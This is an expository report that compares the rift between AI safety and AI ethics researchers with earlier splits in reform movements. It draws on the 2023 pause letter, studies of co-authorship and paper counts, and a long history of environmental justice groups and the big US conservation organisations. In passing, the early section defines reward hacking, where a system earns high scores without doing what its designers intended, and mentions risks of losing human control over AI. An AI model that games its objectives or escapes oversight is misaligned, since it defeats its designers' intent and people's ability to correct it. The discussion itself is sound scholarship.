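# Rifts within reform movements as precedents for the split between AI safety and AI ethics

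## The split between AI safety and AI ethics

AI safety and AI ethics are two communities of researchers, campaigners and policy specialists who worry about how artificial intelligence affects people now or will affect them in the future. AI safety deals mainly with extreme risks from advanced systems, including loss of human control, catastrophic misuse and, in the worst case, human extinction. AI ethics deals mainly with the harms of AI already in use, including biased decisions, surveillance, bad working conditions and companies that are not held accountable for their products.

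A *rift* is a lasting division between groups that outsiders would place in the same cause, such as AI safety and AI ethics. Reform movements have had many rifts. Environmentalists have split over race and class, and animal advocates over whether to reform animal farming or abolish it. People on both sides of the AI split use such histories to explain it, but they draw different lessons from them.

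### Where the two communities came from

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace AI safety to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more capable than people might pursue goals nobody intended. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues turned that worry into an engineering agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its problems included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, and scalable oversight, or how people can supervise work too large or difficult for them to check. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, heavily shaped the field and treats preventing human extinction as a moral priority.

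AI ethics drew on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and much of its early reputation came from audits of real products. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, points to two well-known cases. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial face-analysis software had very different error rates depending on a person's sex and skin colour, and in 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used health algorithm referred too few Black patients for extra care. Since 2018 the field has had two conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society).

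When a system fails, a safety researcher tends to look for a badly specified goal, while an ethics researcher tends to look at the institution that built the system and ask whose interests the goal served. Many writers summarize the difference as long-term versus near-term risk. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) advised dropping that shorthand because many experts had come to expect AI that could rival human control within years rather than decades.

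### The pause letter

The quarrel reached the general public through *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks. The letter's signatories, eventually more than 31,000, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted governments to force the laboratories to stop if they refused. They warned of dangers ranging from propaganda and lost jobs to "nonhuman minds" that might one day replace people, and called for new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on synthetic media and legal liability for harm.

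The letter's first reference was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. All four objected to the letter in a reply of 31 March. They agreed with several of its proposals, including watermarking, and pointed out that they had made them first, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They rejected the "fearmongering and AI hype" around the proposals. The passage of the reply that Axbom (2023) reproduced describes the institute that published the letter as longtermist, meaning that it gives the far future great weight in present choices. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, the version on the website of Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), attributes the harms to the people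 and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asks regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.

So the two sides wanted many of the same laws, but they disagreed about which harms to address first and whether the danger lay in the machines or in the companies. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. In the AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*, the institute's managing director, Sarah Myers West, complained that hypothetical risks were drawing attention from the enforcement people needed at once, a claim with a close parallel in climate policy. The letter's organisers conceded nothing on substance, but in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) they acknowledged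 that not every signatory agreed with them and said that full consensus was not possible.

Two months later, a one-sentence statement declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Bender responded in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that people should worry about what corporations do in the name of AI, not about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films.

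Häggström, whose own work leans toward AI safety, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics. This is weak evidence of which camp is at fault, since the camp that feels short of attention is the one with a reason to complain.

### How separate the two fields are

Prominent people can feud while other researchers carry on with their work, so counts of papers are useful here. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard the irrelevant ones, which left 6,442 papers. They classed papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety and papers that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics. The rest, about one in ten, were mixed. They labeled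 each author the same way, based on all of that author's papers.

Roytburg and Miller then linked every pair of co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of the links joined people from the same camp. If people chose co-authors without regard to camp, the share would be roughly 51%, judging by the paper's other figures. This baseline matters because if nearly all researchers belonged to one camp, nearly all links would fall within it even under random pairing. Among links that involve a safety author, 73.5% join two safety authors, and among links that involve an ethics author, 68.2% join two ethics authors. If each link is counted once for each partner, safety authors therefore hold about 55% of the entries and ethics authors about 45%, so random pairing would give 0.55² + 0.45², or roughly 51%.

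The 83% figure is much higher than 51%. But the calculation works only with two groups, and 51% of the authors in the network are mixed. The count either leaves them out or assigns them to the side they lean towards.

Some of the paper's other claims are weaker than they sound. Roytburg and Miller call the connection between the fields fragile because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between them. When they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of that concentration comes from the structure of the network and would appear between any two groups drawn from it. The evidence that the fields are far apart is better. A chain of at most five co-authorship links connects a safety author to an ethics author in 16.9% of pairs, against 21.5% with shuffled labels. Yet only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors are connected this way, which suggests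 that ethics authors are scattered as much as they are cut off from safety authors. Roytburg and Miller also did not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring specialisms, where co-authors presumably cluster too.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the text of papers from both fields, because co-authorship doesn't show what researchers think of each other. It covers 1,775 ethics papers, the complete output of FAccT and AIES up to July 2025, and 1,780 safety papers. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the safety papers came from an earlier review and from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on engagement (how directly it takes up the other field's positions) and on integration (how far it joins the two fields' concerns in one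 framework). Classing each score as low (below 3) or high gives four modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | low | low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

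Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other side, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. A paper on noisy data that never mentions fairness gets the same score as one that deliberately ignores it. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of them probably had no reason to. The 95% figure therefore shows that the quarrel is absent from most research, not that the fields are hostile. Open attack is rare on both sides. It is more than four times as common in ethics papers, which fits Häggström's impression, but the numbers are tiny, at 26 ethics papers and 6 safety papers. The scores are also rough. When the two researchers checked 272 papers by hand, agreement was only fair to moderate until they had read the model's reasons and revised some of their own judgments.

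The newest count of safety and ethics papers, from November 2026, is by Silva, a critic of AI safety. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics at 6.0%. The ethics share stayed between 5% and 7% throughout. About 78% of the ethics papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 11% of the safety papers, and only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race. Part of that gap follows from Silva's definitions, which classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and relies instead on measures that do not depend on the label, such as the words authors use for racial harm.

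Only 28 of Silva's safety papers deal with scheming, control, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which does not fit the usual picture of the two camps. Most of the safety papers are about how models work internally, how to attack them and how to train them to behave well. Much of what these studies count as safety is ordinary engineering on current models, and people who fear extinction may have written only a small part of it.

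### Who belongs to each community, and who pays

To compare this rift with older ones, this report uses *mainstream organisations* for the side with more money, official access and recognised expertise, such as a conservation charity with lobbyists in the capital. *Challengers* are the side that says the mainstream organisations ignore, exclude or misrepresent it, such as a residents' group whose complaint about a toxic dump the charity never took up. A division may follow a *status line*, meaning credentials, money or access to officials, as when arms-control professors are on one side and street protesters on the other. It may also follow a *demographic line*, meaning race, sex, class or nationality, as when white women lead a feminist organisation and women of color leave it. The two lines often coincide, which makes it hard to tell which one caused the division.

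Critics of the pause letter spoke as challengers, and some evidence suggests that the split follows differences in status. The Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute €3,531,696 in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. Company executives signed the extinction statement. The risk frameworks that leading AI developers publish mostly focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and Silva found only two, from NVIDIA and Cohere, that cover discrimination. In *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), a governance researcher says of a conference meant for both fields that "the safety groups have money and presence".

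The evidence on funding consists of one person's remark and some fragments, with no total for what each community receives. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not study funding, though they allow that it may be a primary cause of the confrontation. A person's employer does not reliably show which community they belong to either. Gebru and Mitchell both worked on ethics at Google, and Mitchell had moved to another AI company, Hugging Face, by the time of the letter.

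The evidence for a demographic divide is even thinner. The sample of AI researchers in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) was 85.3% men and 10.4% women, while *Enduring Disparities in the Workplace* (2025) cites a figure of around 22% women for the field. Neither figure separates safety from ethics, and the gap between them shows that even the overall share is uncertain. Race is harder still to assess, because Silva counted the groups named in abstracts, not the groups their authors belong to. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that scholars have begun to study AI safety as a community but that equivalent work on AI ethics is largely lacking. Mitchell's word "privilege" may well describe a real difference in who belongs to each side, but these figures cannot confirm it.

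The evidence on discipline and country is stronger. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in 2026, of whom 47% worked in North America and 44% in Europe, so both camps work largely in the same rich countries. Technical researchers, a category that includes alignment, reported less collaboration across disciplines than governance or social researchers did. Silva's counts of methods are consistent with this, as about 1% of safety papers study human participants, compared with roughly a tenth of ethics papers.

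### People in neither camp, and repair

In the 2024 conference paper *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the camps as "overlapping communities". They argue that views on AI are too varied to sort into two camps, and that doing so makes the conflict worse because it removes people who might surprise their own side by agreeing with the other. The mixed half of Roytburg and Miller's network supports their claim of overlap, as does a survey by Bo and colleagues in which 77 of 93 researchers reported more than one research area, although the team recruited mostly through a conference for people already interested in both fields.

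Some prominent people have refused to choose between addressing present harms and addressing uncertain future hazards. Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, endorsed a working group's view that both need urgent attention, as VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported. Gebru signed the statement Nelson shared.

*Repair* means any change meant to end a rift: hiring, shared money, a joint campaign, a merger or official recognition. People in AI have made a few attempts. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, called in a joint letter for three US policies to deal with both current and future harms. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI now holds an annual conference, where Bo and colleagues found most of their respondents. Several valued the meeting, but one social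 researcher, who wanted the fields to engage properly with each other's methods, said that the bridging "didn't quite work this year".

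## Five readings of the precedents

Whether a joint conference can repair the split between AI safety and AI ethics depends on what caused it. A conference will not fix a lack of funding for AI ethics researchers, and if the two sides disagree about the technology, meeting may only make the disagreement clearer. Writers on AI have explained the split in at least five ways, and each explanation also fits some rifts in older movements. Few of these writers say what their explanation implies for other movements, so readers have to infer its predictions from the argument.

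### Exclusion

On the exclusion reading, a rift divides people with power from people without it, and the arguments over ideas come afterwards. Bristow and colleagues collected the criticisms that AI ethics researchers make of AI safety, which they describe as a closed group of highly educated white men, mostly from elite universities and fairly wealthy, secular backgrounds. Such a group can sincerely believe it speaks for all humanity while overlooking harms its members never face. Bender said in 2023 that AI is unlikely to hurt members of the elite until it has hurt everybody else. An executive has little to fear from software that wrongly cuts off welfare payments, but would die with everyone else if machines took over.

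The charge also concerns money and jobs. According to the critics, AI safety has been better than AI ethics at recruiting students, placing sympathetic people in influential posts and getting governments to adopt its framing of the problem. Some researchers' careers suffered because they raised ethical concerns, often at companies that now invest in safety. Some people in AI safety deny that there is any imbalance of resources, and the evidence is too fragmentary to settle the question. If the critics are right, inviting challengers to a meeting changes little, because the mainstream organisations still set the agenda and pay the staff, and the rift will close only when those organisations share control of the budget and the decisions.

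Exclusion can happen without anyone mentioning race or money. *Boundary work* is a group's effort to define who counts as a legitimate member or expert. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn introduced the term in 1983 to describe how scientists separate science from everything else, and he found no fixed definition behind their claims. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall, for example, called science practical and tested by experiment when he contrasted it with religion, but theoretical and valuable for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Each description helped him compete with a different rival for public money and authority.

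Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see boundary work in AI when researchers argue over who does "real" safety or "serious" ethics, which conferences confer status and which problems deserve funding. One social researcher told Bo and colleagues that AI safety does not yet accept studies of human participants as a necessary part of evaluating a system. But boundary work does not prove bad faith. Gieryn also described how anatomists in Edinburgh kept phrenologists, who read character from the shape of the skull, out of science. The anatomists had positions to protect, but they were also right about phrenology.

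Bristow and colleagues doubt that the split in AI follows demographic lines as neatly as the critics suggest. People in many demographic groups, on the political left and right, take the prospect of uncontrollable AI seriously, while others in the same groups do not.

### Disagreement

On the disagreement reading, the two sides want different things, or they share a goal but have different *theories of change*, meaning accounts of how their actions will achieve it. Who belongs to each side is incidental. Bristow and colleagues trace much of the AI split to a factual disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. People in AI safety generally expect continued progress to produce systems that nobody can control, while people in AI ethics tend to put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. Two researchers of the same sex, class and nationality who disagree about this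 will spend a research budget differently.

Häggström breaks the case for worry into three premises, which makes it easier to see where people disagree. The premises are that people can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, that they can do it in the not-too-distant future, and that the machine's goals will clash with human welfare unless they take great care. Häggström accepts that anyone who rejects one of these premises has much less reason to fund AI safety. Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the AI industry, dismissed the danger as a "ghost story", and Häggström writes that if she is right, there is a strong case for moving the money elsewhere.

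Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues the opposing case. It accepts that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for instance if a military built it into its nuclear weapons, but holds that flawed and fairly stupid systems are more likely to cause such a disaster than superintelligent ones. A harsher article in Scientific American called the reports AI companies use to justify their warnings "pseudoscientific".

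AI safety and AI ethics also differ in their values. Bristow and colleagues describe AI safety as broadly utilitarian, meaning that it tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations. AI ethics gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens. No forecast would settle this difference, because two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whom to help first.

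Research papers give the disagreement reading some support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that papers attacking the other field and papers trying to join the two are both unusually likely to deal with human values. Moral reasoning is a topic in about 31% of each kind. Reward modelling, which trains a system on a learned estimate of what people want, is a topic in 38% of the attacking papers and 25% of the joining ones. Each topic appears in only about 10% of papers that do not engage with the other field. These percentages are rough, since there are only 32 attacking papers. The attacking papers question whether anyone can combine the conflicting values of many people into a single training target, and hiring different people would not answer that question.

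A person's beliefs may depend on their background. Bristow and colleagues suspect that the difference in values comes partly from differences in privilege. Häggström, in a passage he labels speculative, suggests that many AI ethicists see every issue as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups, and so struggle to make sense of a danger that would kill everyone alike. Critics of AI safety similarly trace its concerns to the outlook of rich men, but neither argument shows whether the danger is real.

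### Division of labour

The AI policy specialist Séb Krier has compared the two communities to engineers who work on geothermal power and on carbon capture. Both groups help limit climate change, the first by replacing fossil fuels and the second by trapping carbon dioxide. They can go to different conferences and read different journals without anyone calling it a rift.

Häggström, who wants the two AI communities to unite, grants that their names reflect a real division of labour. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh give reasons to keep it. Separate groups can pursue independent research that a forced merger would dilute, and they can present a united front to regulators without first resolving their philosophical differences. Bristow and colleagues would extend the division to government by making different departments responsible for different risks. On this reading, the finding that 95% of papers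 do not engage with the other field is not alarming.

The comparison with engineers holds only if each group can do its work without disrupting the other's, which is not always possible in AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding by Laura Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic speech in language models can bias the models against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either one alone. A team that works on one safeguard and leaves the other to colleagues may therefore undo the colleagues' work. Some problems also fall between the fields, and no one takes responsibility for them. Even specialists whose work is compatible can fight over the same grants, as geothermal and carbon-capture engineers might over subsidies.

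### Costly quarrel

Other writers think that the quarrel itself causes most of the harm. Häggström adds a third camp to the debate, the *accelerationists*, who fear that regulation will delay the benefits of AI. Any two of the camps can side against the third. In a public debate in June 2023, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (not the Margaret Mitchell who helped to write *Stochastic Parrots*) argued against Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, who took the risk of extinction seriously. Häggström thinks AI safety and AI ethics are the natural allies, because both want companies to be cautious and accelerationists play down the worries of both.

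Häggström quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote two weeks after the release of ChatGPT that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by AI "need to get on the same side right away". He argued that the leading companies could not control their systems, so neither group would get what it wanted. In an article for the news site Vox, *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, Piper (2022) had already observed that the two communities often worked on similar problems, and had compared the situation to climate change, where campaigners likewise face damage now and worse damage later. One researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the methods are different, but the mental structure is the same".

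A more political version of the argument starts from the power of a few AI companies, which decide what to build and release with little outside control. That freedom lets them sell biased products now and could let them build uncontrollable ones later. People who disagree about which harm is worse can therefore still campaign together for laws that slow these firms down or open them to scrutiny. Bristow and colleagues list joint open letters that called for the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes and for legal protection of independent researchers who test AI systems.

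Whether the quarrel does harm depends partly on whether attention to one side takes attention from the other. Häggström points out that news about extinction could instead enlarge the audience for all worries about AI, including those of AI ethics. He cites two early studies. Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics and found a substantial net increase in the months after the open letters of spring 2023. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first learned about AI safety concerns gave more support to work on AI ethics problems. Neither study is conclusive. For example, the spread of ChatGPT at the same time could explain the rise that Grunewald measured.

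The AI ethicist Émile Torres rejects the idea that the two communities share an opponent, which is the basis for a proposed alliance against the AI companies. In Torres's account, AI safety and accelerationism grew out of the same futurist movements, and people who now ask for a slowdown will join the race as soon as they think they have worked out how to control AI. Häggström considers this argument divisive but concedes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement and then raced ahead.

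### No common movement

Talk of repairing the split between AI safety and AI ethics assumes that they were once a single movement. Bender's July 2023 post *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* objects to the word "schism" because it implies the same thing. The two fields' separate origins support that objection.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the term "artificial intelligence" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies, existing or near-term. On that view, the two communities may not share a subject, because AI safety would be studying a machine that does not exist, while AI ethics studies particular products that companies sell as AI, such as face recognition and hiring software.

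According to Bristow and colleagues, the same post also traces the concerns of AI safety to eugenics and finds nothing of value in them. The two fields could have separate origins even if this harsher claim were false, and groups with no common past can still form alliances.

Outsiders tend to see AI safety and AI ethics as a single cause. Häggström recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson admitted in November 2022 that, until a few months earlier, he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. But this kind of mistake is poor evidence that the two fields share a history. In older movements, too, groups that outsiders lump together may never have regarded each other as allies.

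### What each reading predicts

The five readings lead to different expectations about where the line falls, what closes the rift and whether it opens again.

| Reading | Where the line falls | What repairs the rift | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | Along race, sex, class, nationality or status | Shared money and shared control over decisions | The rift stays closed unless the mainstream organisations take the money or control back |
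| Disagreement | Along goals, beliefs about the facts or theories of change | Evidence that changes minds, or a change of goal | The rift returns whenever a decision forces a choice between the two positions |
| Division of labour | Along professions and specialisms, with little hostility | Nothing beyond separate budgets and some coordination | Friction returns when budgets shrink |
| Costly quarrel | Along old grievances and rivalries, between groups with similar demands | A joint campaign against a shared opponent | The rift stays closed as long as the opponent remains a threat |
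| No common movement | Between groups with separate founders, members and ideas from the start | Nothing, though the groups may ally on a single issue | The alliance ends with the issue |

Roytburg and Miller recommend shared research programmes and venues, which should work if the split is a damaging quarrel. If the split comes from exclusion, the programmes would fail unless both sides shared control of the funding.

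The exclusion reading is less plausible if a rift outlasts a real transfer of money and power, or if it divides people of the same race, class and standing. Adding a few board members would not be a fair test, because the mainstream organisations could still outvote them. The disagreement reading predicts that transferring money and power will not be enough to end a rift. It is less plausible if the two sides reconcile soon after the mainstream organisations share their money, without anyone changing their mind about goals or tactics, or if groups that demand the same laws still refuse to campaign together.

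Open hostility is evidence against reading a split as a division of labour, especially if each side tries to discredit the other with donors or officials. So is a remedy from one group that harms the people the other is trying to protect. The case for ending a damaging quarrel is weaker if the sides still distrust each other after winning a campaign together, if one depends on its supposed opponent for income, or if the groups achieved more apart than together, as might happen when radicals make moderates look reasonable. Records of a shared organisation, members or funds from before the split would refute the claim that there was never a common movement. The claim would matter less if a temporary alliance became a permanent organisation.

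More than one reading can be true of the same rift. The "costly quarrel" reading is mostly about consequences, and a quarrel can harm a movement whether it began with exclusion or with a disagreement over goals. Exclusion and disagreement are especially hard to tell apart, because the people an organisation shuts out often live differently from its members and so want different things. A family beside a toxic dump and a lawyer who protects wilderness may differ in income, race and priorities.

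The most useful cases are those in which an organisation changed either its goals or its people, but not both. If it adopted the challengers' demands but kept its leaders, and the challengers came back, the disagreement was probably the main cause of the rift. If it hired and funded challengers but kept its old goals, and they stayed, exclusion is the better explanation. A repair has to survive a budget cut, a change of leadership or a hard decision before anyone can call it lasting.

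## Environmental justice groups and the large US conservation organisations

The rift that best fits the exclusion reading is between the large US conservation organisations, such as the Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society, and the environmental justice movement, whose members fight pollution in poor neighbourhoods and communities of color. In 1990 environmental justice activists put their complaint in writing and set a deadline. Twenty years later one of them said that the mainstream organisations had misunderstood it.

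### A coalition in the 1970s

Most histories of environmental justice begin in 1982, when people in Warren County, North Carolina, protested against the dumping of PCBs, a family of toxic industrial chemicals. Rector's *The Spirit of Black Lake* goes back to May 1976, when the United Auto Workers hosted more than 350 people from 140 organisations at its education centre in Black Lake, Michigan, to discuss pollution, jobs and racial justice together. The Sierra Club, the Wilderness Society, Friends of the Earth and the Izaak Walton League sent representatives, and the National Audubon Society and the National Wildlife Federation gave money. All six would receive the accusing letter of 1990. The conference is some evidence that the two sides once had a common movement, but not strong evidence, since it lasted less than a week and ran on little more than $30,000 of contributions.

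The participants shared a problem that UAW leaders called environmental blackmail. When officials tried to enforce pollution rules, a company would threaten to close the plant, and the workers who breathed the worst of the pollution had to choose between their health and their wages. Chrysler made such a threat in 1971 over a Detroit foundry with about 3,000 workers. Workers would have less to fear from these threats if they could easily find other jobs, so unions, civil rights activists and many environmentalists at Black Lake backed the Humphrey-Hawkins bill, which aimed to cut adult unemployment to 3% within four years. The UAW's president, Leonard Woodcock, also thought companies were exaggerating, since they had blamed pollution control for 75 plant closings since 1971, less than 1% of the total.

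Black activists had made some of the 1990 complaints years earlier. At a union meeting in Detroit, a Black car worker listed rats, lead poisoning and piles of garbage in the inner city, and asked why the union wanted members to get excited about clean air in Escanaba, a holiday spot in northern Michigan. Bayard Rustin, a leading civil rights strategist, wrote in 1975 that environmentalists were militant mainly about wildlife, rural peace and "their beloved vacation spots". Rustin supported strong pollution controls but objected to the "class and racial bias" of the organisations that campaigned for them.

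Rector blames hard times for much of the coalition's collapse. Unemployment in Detroit reached 23.6% in 1975, and that year the UAW's leaders asked Congress to delay limits on car emissions. By the mid-1980s plant closures and the Reagan administration's attacks on labour, civil rights and environmental laws had put all the partners on the defensive. Unions bargained over concessions, the national environmental organisations became more professional and corporate, and people in polluted neighbourhoods fought dumps and incinerators with little hope of help from Washington.

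According to a 2010 article in the magazine High Country News, the United Church of Christ's racial justice commission, led by Ben Chavis, documented in 1987 that toxic waste facilities stood mainly in communities of colour. Paul Ruffins, a Black environmentalist and editor writing around 1990, thought the conservation movement had unintentionally helped cause this by winning rules that made waste disposal safer but did not reduce the amount of waste. Operators then built the new, officially approved dumps mostly in poor Black areas of the Deep South. If Ruffins was right, the movement's division of labour had failed, because one group's remedy had harmed the people another group was trying to protect.

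### The letters of 1990

Early in 1990 the Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project, a New Orleans group that began by campaigning for housing, joined other social justice groups in writing to the largest environmental organisations. They called racism and the "whiteness" of the environmental movement its Achilles heel. On 16 March the SouthWest Organizing Project (1990), or SWOP, a community group in Albuquerque, sent its own letter to the Group of Ten, which included the Sierra Club, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) and the Environmental Defense Fund. About a hundred people signed it, including clergy, academics, union organisers, a Pueblo governor and Chavis.

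SWOP gave six examples, and four of them concerned land:

- **El Malpais.** The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society had supported a 1987 law that created a national monument in New Mexico and took in 13,000 acres of what SWOP called the ancestral holdings of Acoma Pueblo.
- **The Albuquerque petroglyphs.** A proposed monument around centuries-old rock carvings included part of a land grant owned by Chicano (Mexican American) heirs. A local group with ties to the Sierra Club opposed the heirs' interests.
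- **Sheep grazing.** The Audubon Society and the Nature Conservancy opposed grazing on two wildlife areas by a successful Chicano-run business project in one of the poorest parts of the country. Tourism development was eating up the private pasture, and SWOP said that many people considered the grazing ecologically sound.
- **Debt-for-nature swaps.** A poor country signs over land for conservation, and in exchange its creditors cancel part of its debt or a conservation group buys the debt at a discount. SWOP objected that these deals treated the debt as legitimate, could turn conservation groups into creditors and might not benefit the people who lived on the land.

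The other two examples were the shortage of people of color among executives and board members, and donations from companies such as Exxon, Dow, DuPont and Waste Management. SWOP argued that an organisation accountable to polluters could not represent the people affected by their pollution.

The signatories wanted the Group of Ten to stop operating in communities of color within 60 days, until leaders from those communities made up 35–40% of its entire staff. They also asked for a list of every staff member of non-European descent, with salary range and type of job, and for a halt to fundraising in their communities until the two sides had met. Ruffins sympathised with the charges but thought withdrawing from those communities was the wrong response. He wanted the large organisations to hire more widely and to give money, office space and mailing lists to independent groups led by people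 of color.

### Hiring or land

Outsiders mostly noticed the hiring demand. In December 1990 The Christian Science Monitor's *`Green' Is Not White* reported that minority groups were telling the large organisations to hire more minorities if they wanted to keep working and raising money in minority communities. In the 2010 High Country News account, the president of the Wilderness Society, Bill Meadows, recalled that diversity "became a pretty serious issue" after the letter arrived. The same article quoted SWOP's director, Richard Moore, on grazing disputes and on conservation groups that pushed for laws without consulting the people affected. Moore had also approached the organisers of Earth Day, who told him that uranium mining and contaminated groundwater were not relevant.

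Michael Leon Guerrero, in *Letter of intent*, answered that many environmentalists had misread the letters. He argued that people of color were calling on environmentalists to join a wider struggle for economic and social justice and to stop taking positions "fundamentally at odds" with their communities, rather than asking to join the environmental movement and its agenda. He added that the letters to conservation groups were part of a longer series. The last went to the Environmental Protection Agency and, by his account, forced the agency to become more responsive.

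The March 1990 letter contains support for each side. Most of its examples concern land and livelihood, as Leon Guerrero said, but every demand concerns staff, information, fundraising or a meeting. The signatories did not ask the Sierra Club to reverse its position on El Malpais, or the Audubon Society to accept the sheep. A reader who skipped to the demands could conclude in good faith that the remedy was recruitment.

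The signatories called racism a root cause of the organisations' failure to act on pollution in their communities, so they expected different people in charge to make different decisions. A follow-up letter of 24 May supports this interpretation. The Southwest Network for Environmental & Economic Justice (1990), which activists had formed at a SWOP meeting in April, sent it to Greenpeace and eight other groups. The network thanked Greenpeace for its past support but recommended a share of 50% of staff and board within a year, which was higher than SWOP had demanded of the Group of Ten. It wanted the new people to be accountable to their communities, and asked the groups to share decisions about their programmes and not to compete with local organisations for money. The network meant hiring to transfer control, as the exclusion reading would predict.

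Control would not have settled every dispute, however. Consultation might have resolved the argument over grazing if grazing really was harmless to wildlife. At El Malpais, people who wanted a federal monument and people who wanted the Pueblo to keep its land could have understood each other perfectly and still disagreed. SWOP also complained in the letter that conservationists were helping to shut down industries that employed people of color while ignoring their need to survive, much as the car workers had feared at Black Lake.

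### The Sierra Club's response

Figures from the time support the complaint about staff. Ruffins cites an informal 1988 survey of eleven environmental organisations, in which minorities made up 1.8% of professional staff and held six board seats in total. In the Los Angeles Times' *Race, Poverty Issues Grow Among Environmentalists*, Gerry Stover, a Black recruiter for several of the large groups, put that share of professional staff at 2%. The Wilderness Society had five minority employees among 130 professionals, or about 4%.

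Michael Fischer, the Sierra Club's executive director, said that minorities rarely applied, although the Club advertised in ethnic publications. Stover pointed to the terms of the jobs, as large environmental groups paid less than the market rate and expected applicants to have volunteered in the movement. These terms favour people who can afford to work for little or nothing. They can exclude minority applicants even when managers are not prejudiced, and they also affect poor white applicants.

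Status divided the movement even where race did not. Many of the small anti-toxics groups had fewer than a hundred members and operated from homes or churches, and Stover thought they resented the money and attention that went to the large ones. Residents of Ponca City, Oklahoma, a low-income and racially mixed community, camped on the lawn of the state Capitol for three months and sued an oil company before winning a $23 million settlement. The president of the Wilderness Society conceded that some big environmental groups had not been much help to such campaigns. Race still mattered, since the Southwest Network was unhappy that so few people of color led the smaller organisations too.

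Fischer told High Country News that his first reaction to SWOP's letter was "irritation and resentment". He had fasted with the farmworkers' leader Cesar Chavez and was already trying to persuade his board to fund communities of color that were fighting toxic dumps and uranium mines. One board member, trembling with anger, complained that Fischer was trying to turn a conservation group into "a social welfare organization". Fischer came to see the letter as useful in that argument. The split therefore also divided the Club's own leaders, who disagreed about what the Club was for.

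In 1991 Fischer and John Adams, the director of NRDC, attended the first People of Color Environmental Leadership Summit in Washington, where about 650 activists drew up the 17 principles of environmental justice that became the movement's foundation. A panel criticised the two men on stage for three hours and then gave them three minutes to reply. Fischer promised to make environmental justice an integral part of the Sierra Club. At the Club's centenary in 1992 he went further, inviting people of color to a "friendly takeover" and calling for environmental justice to be the Club's primary goal in its second century. He left the Club that year.

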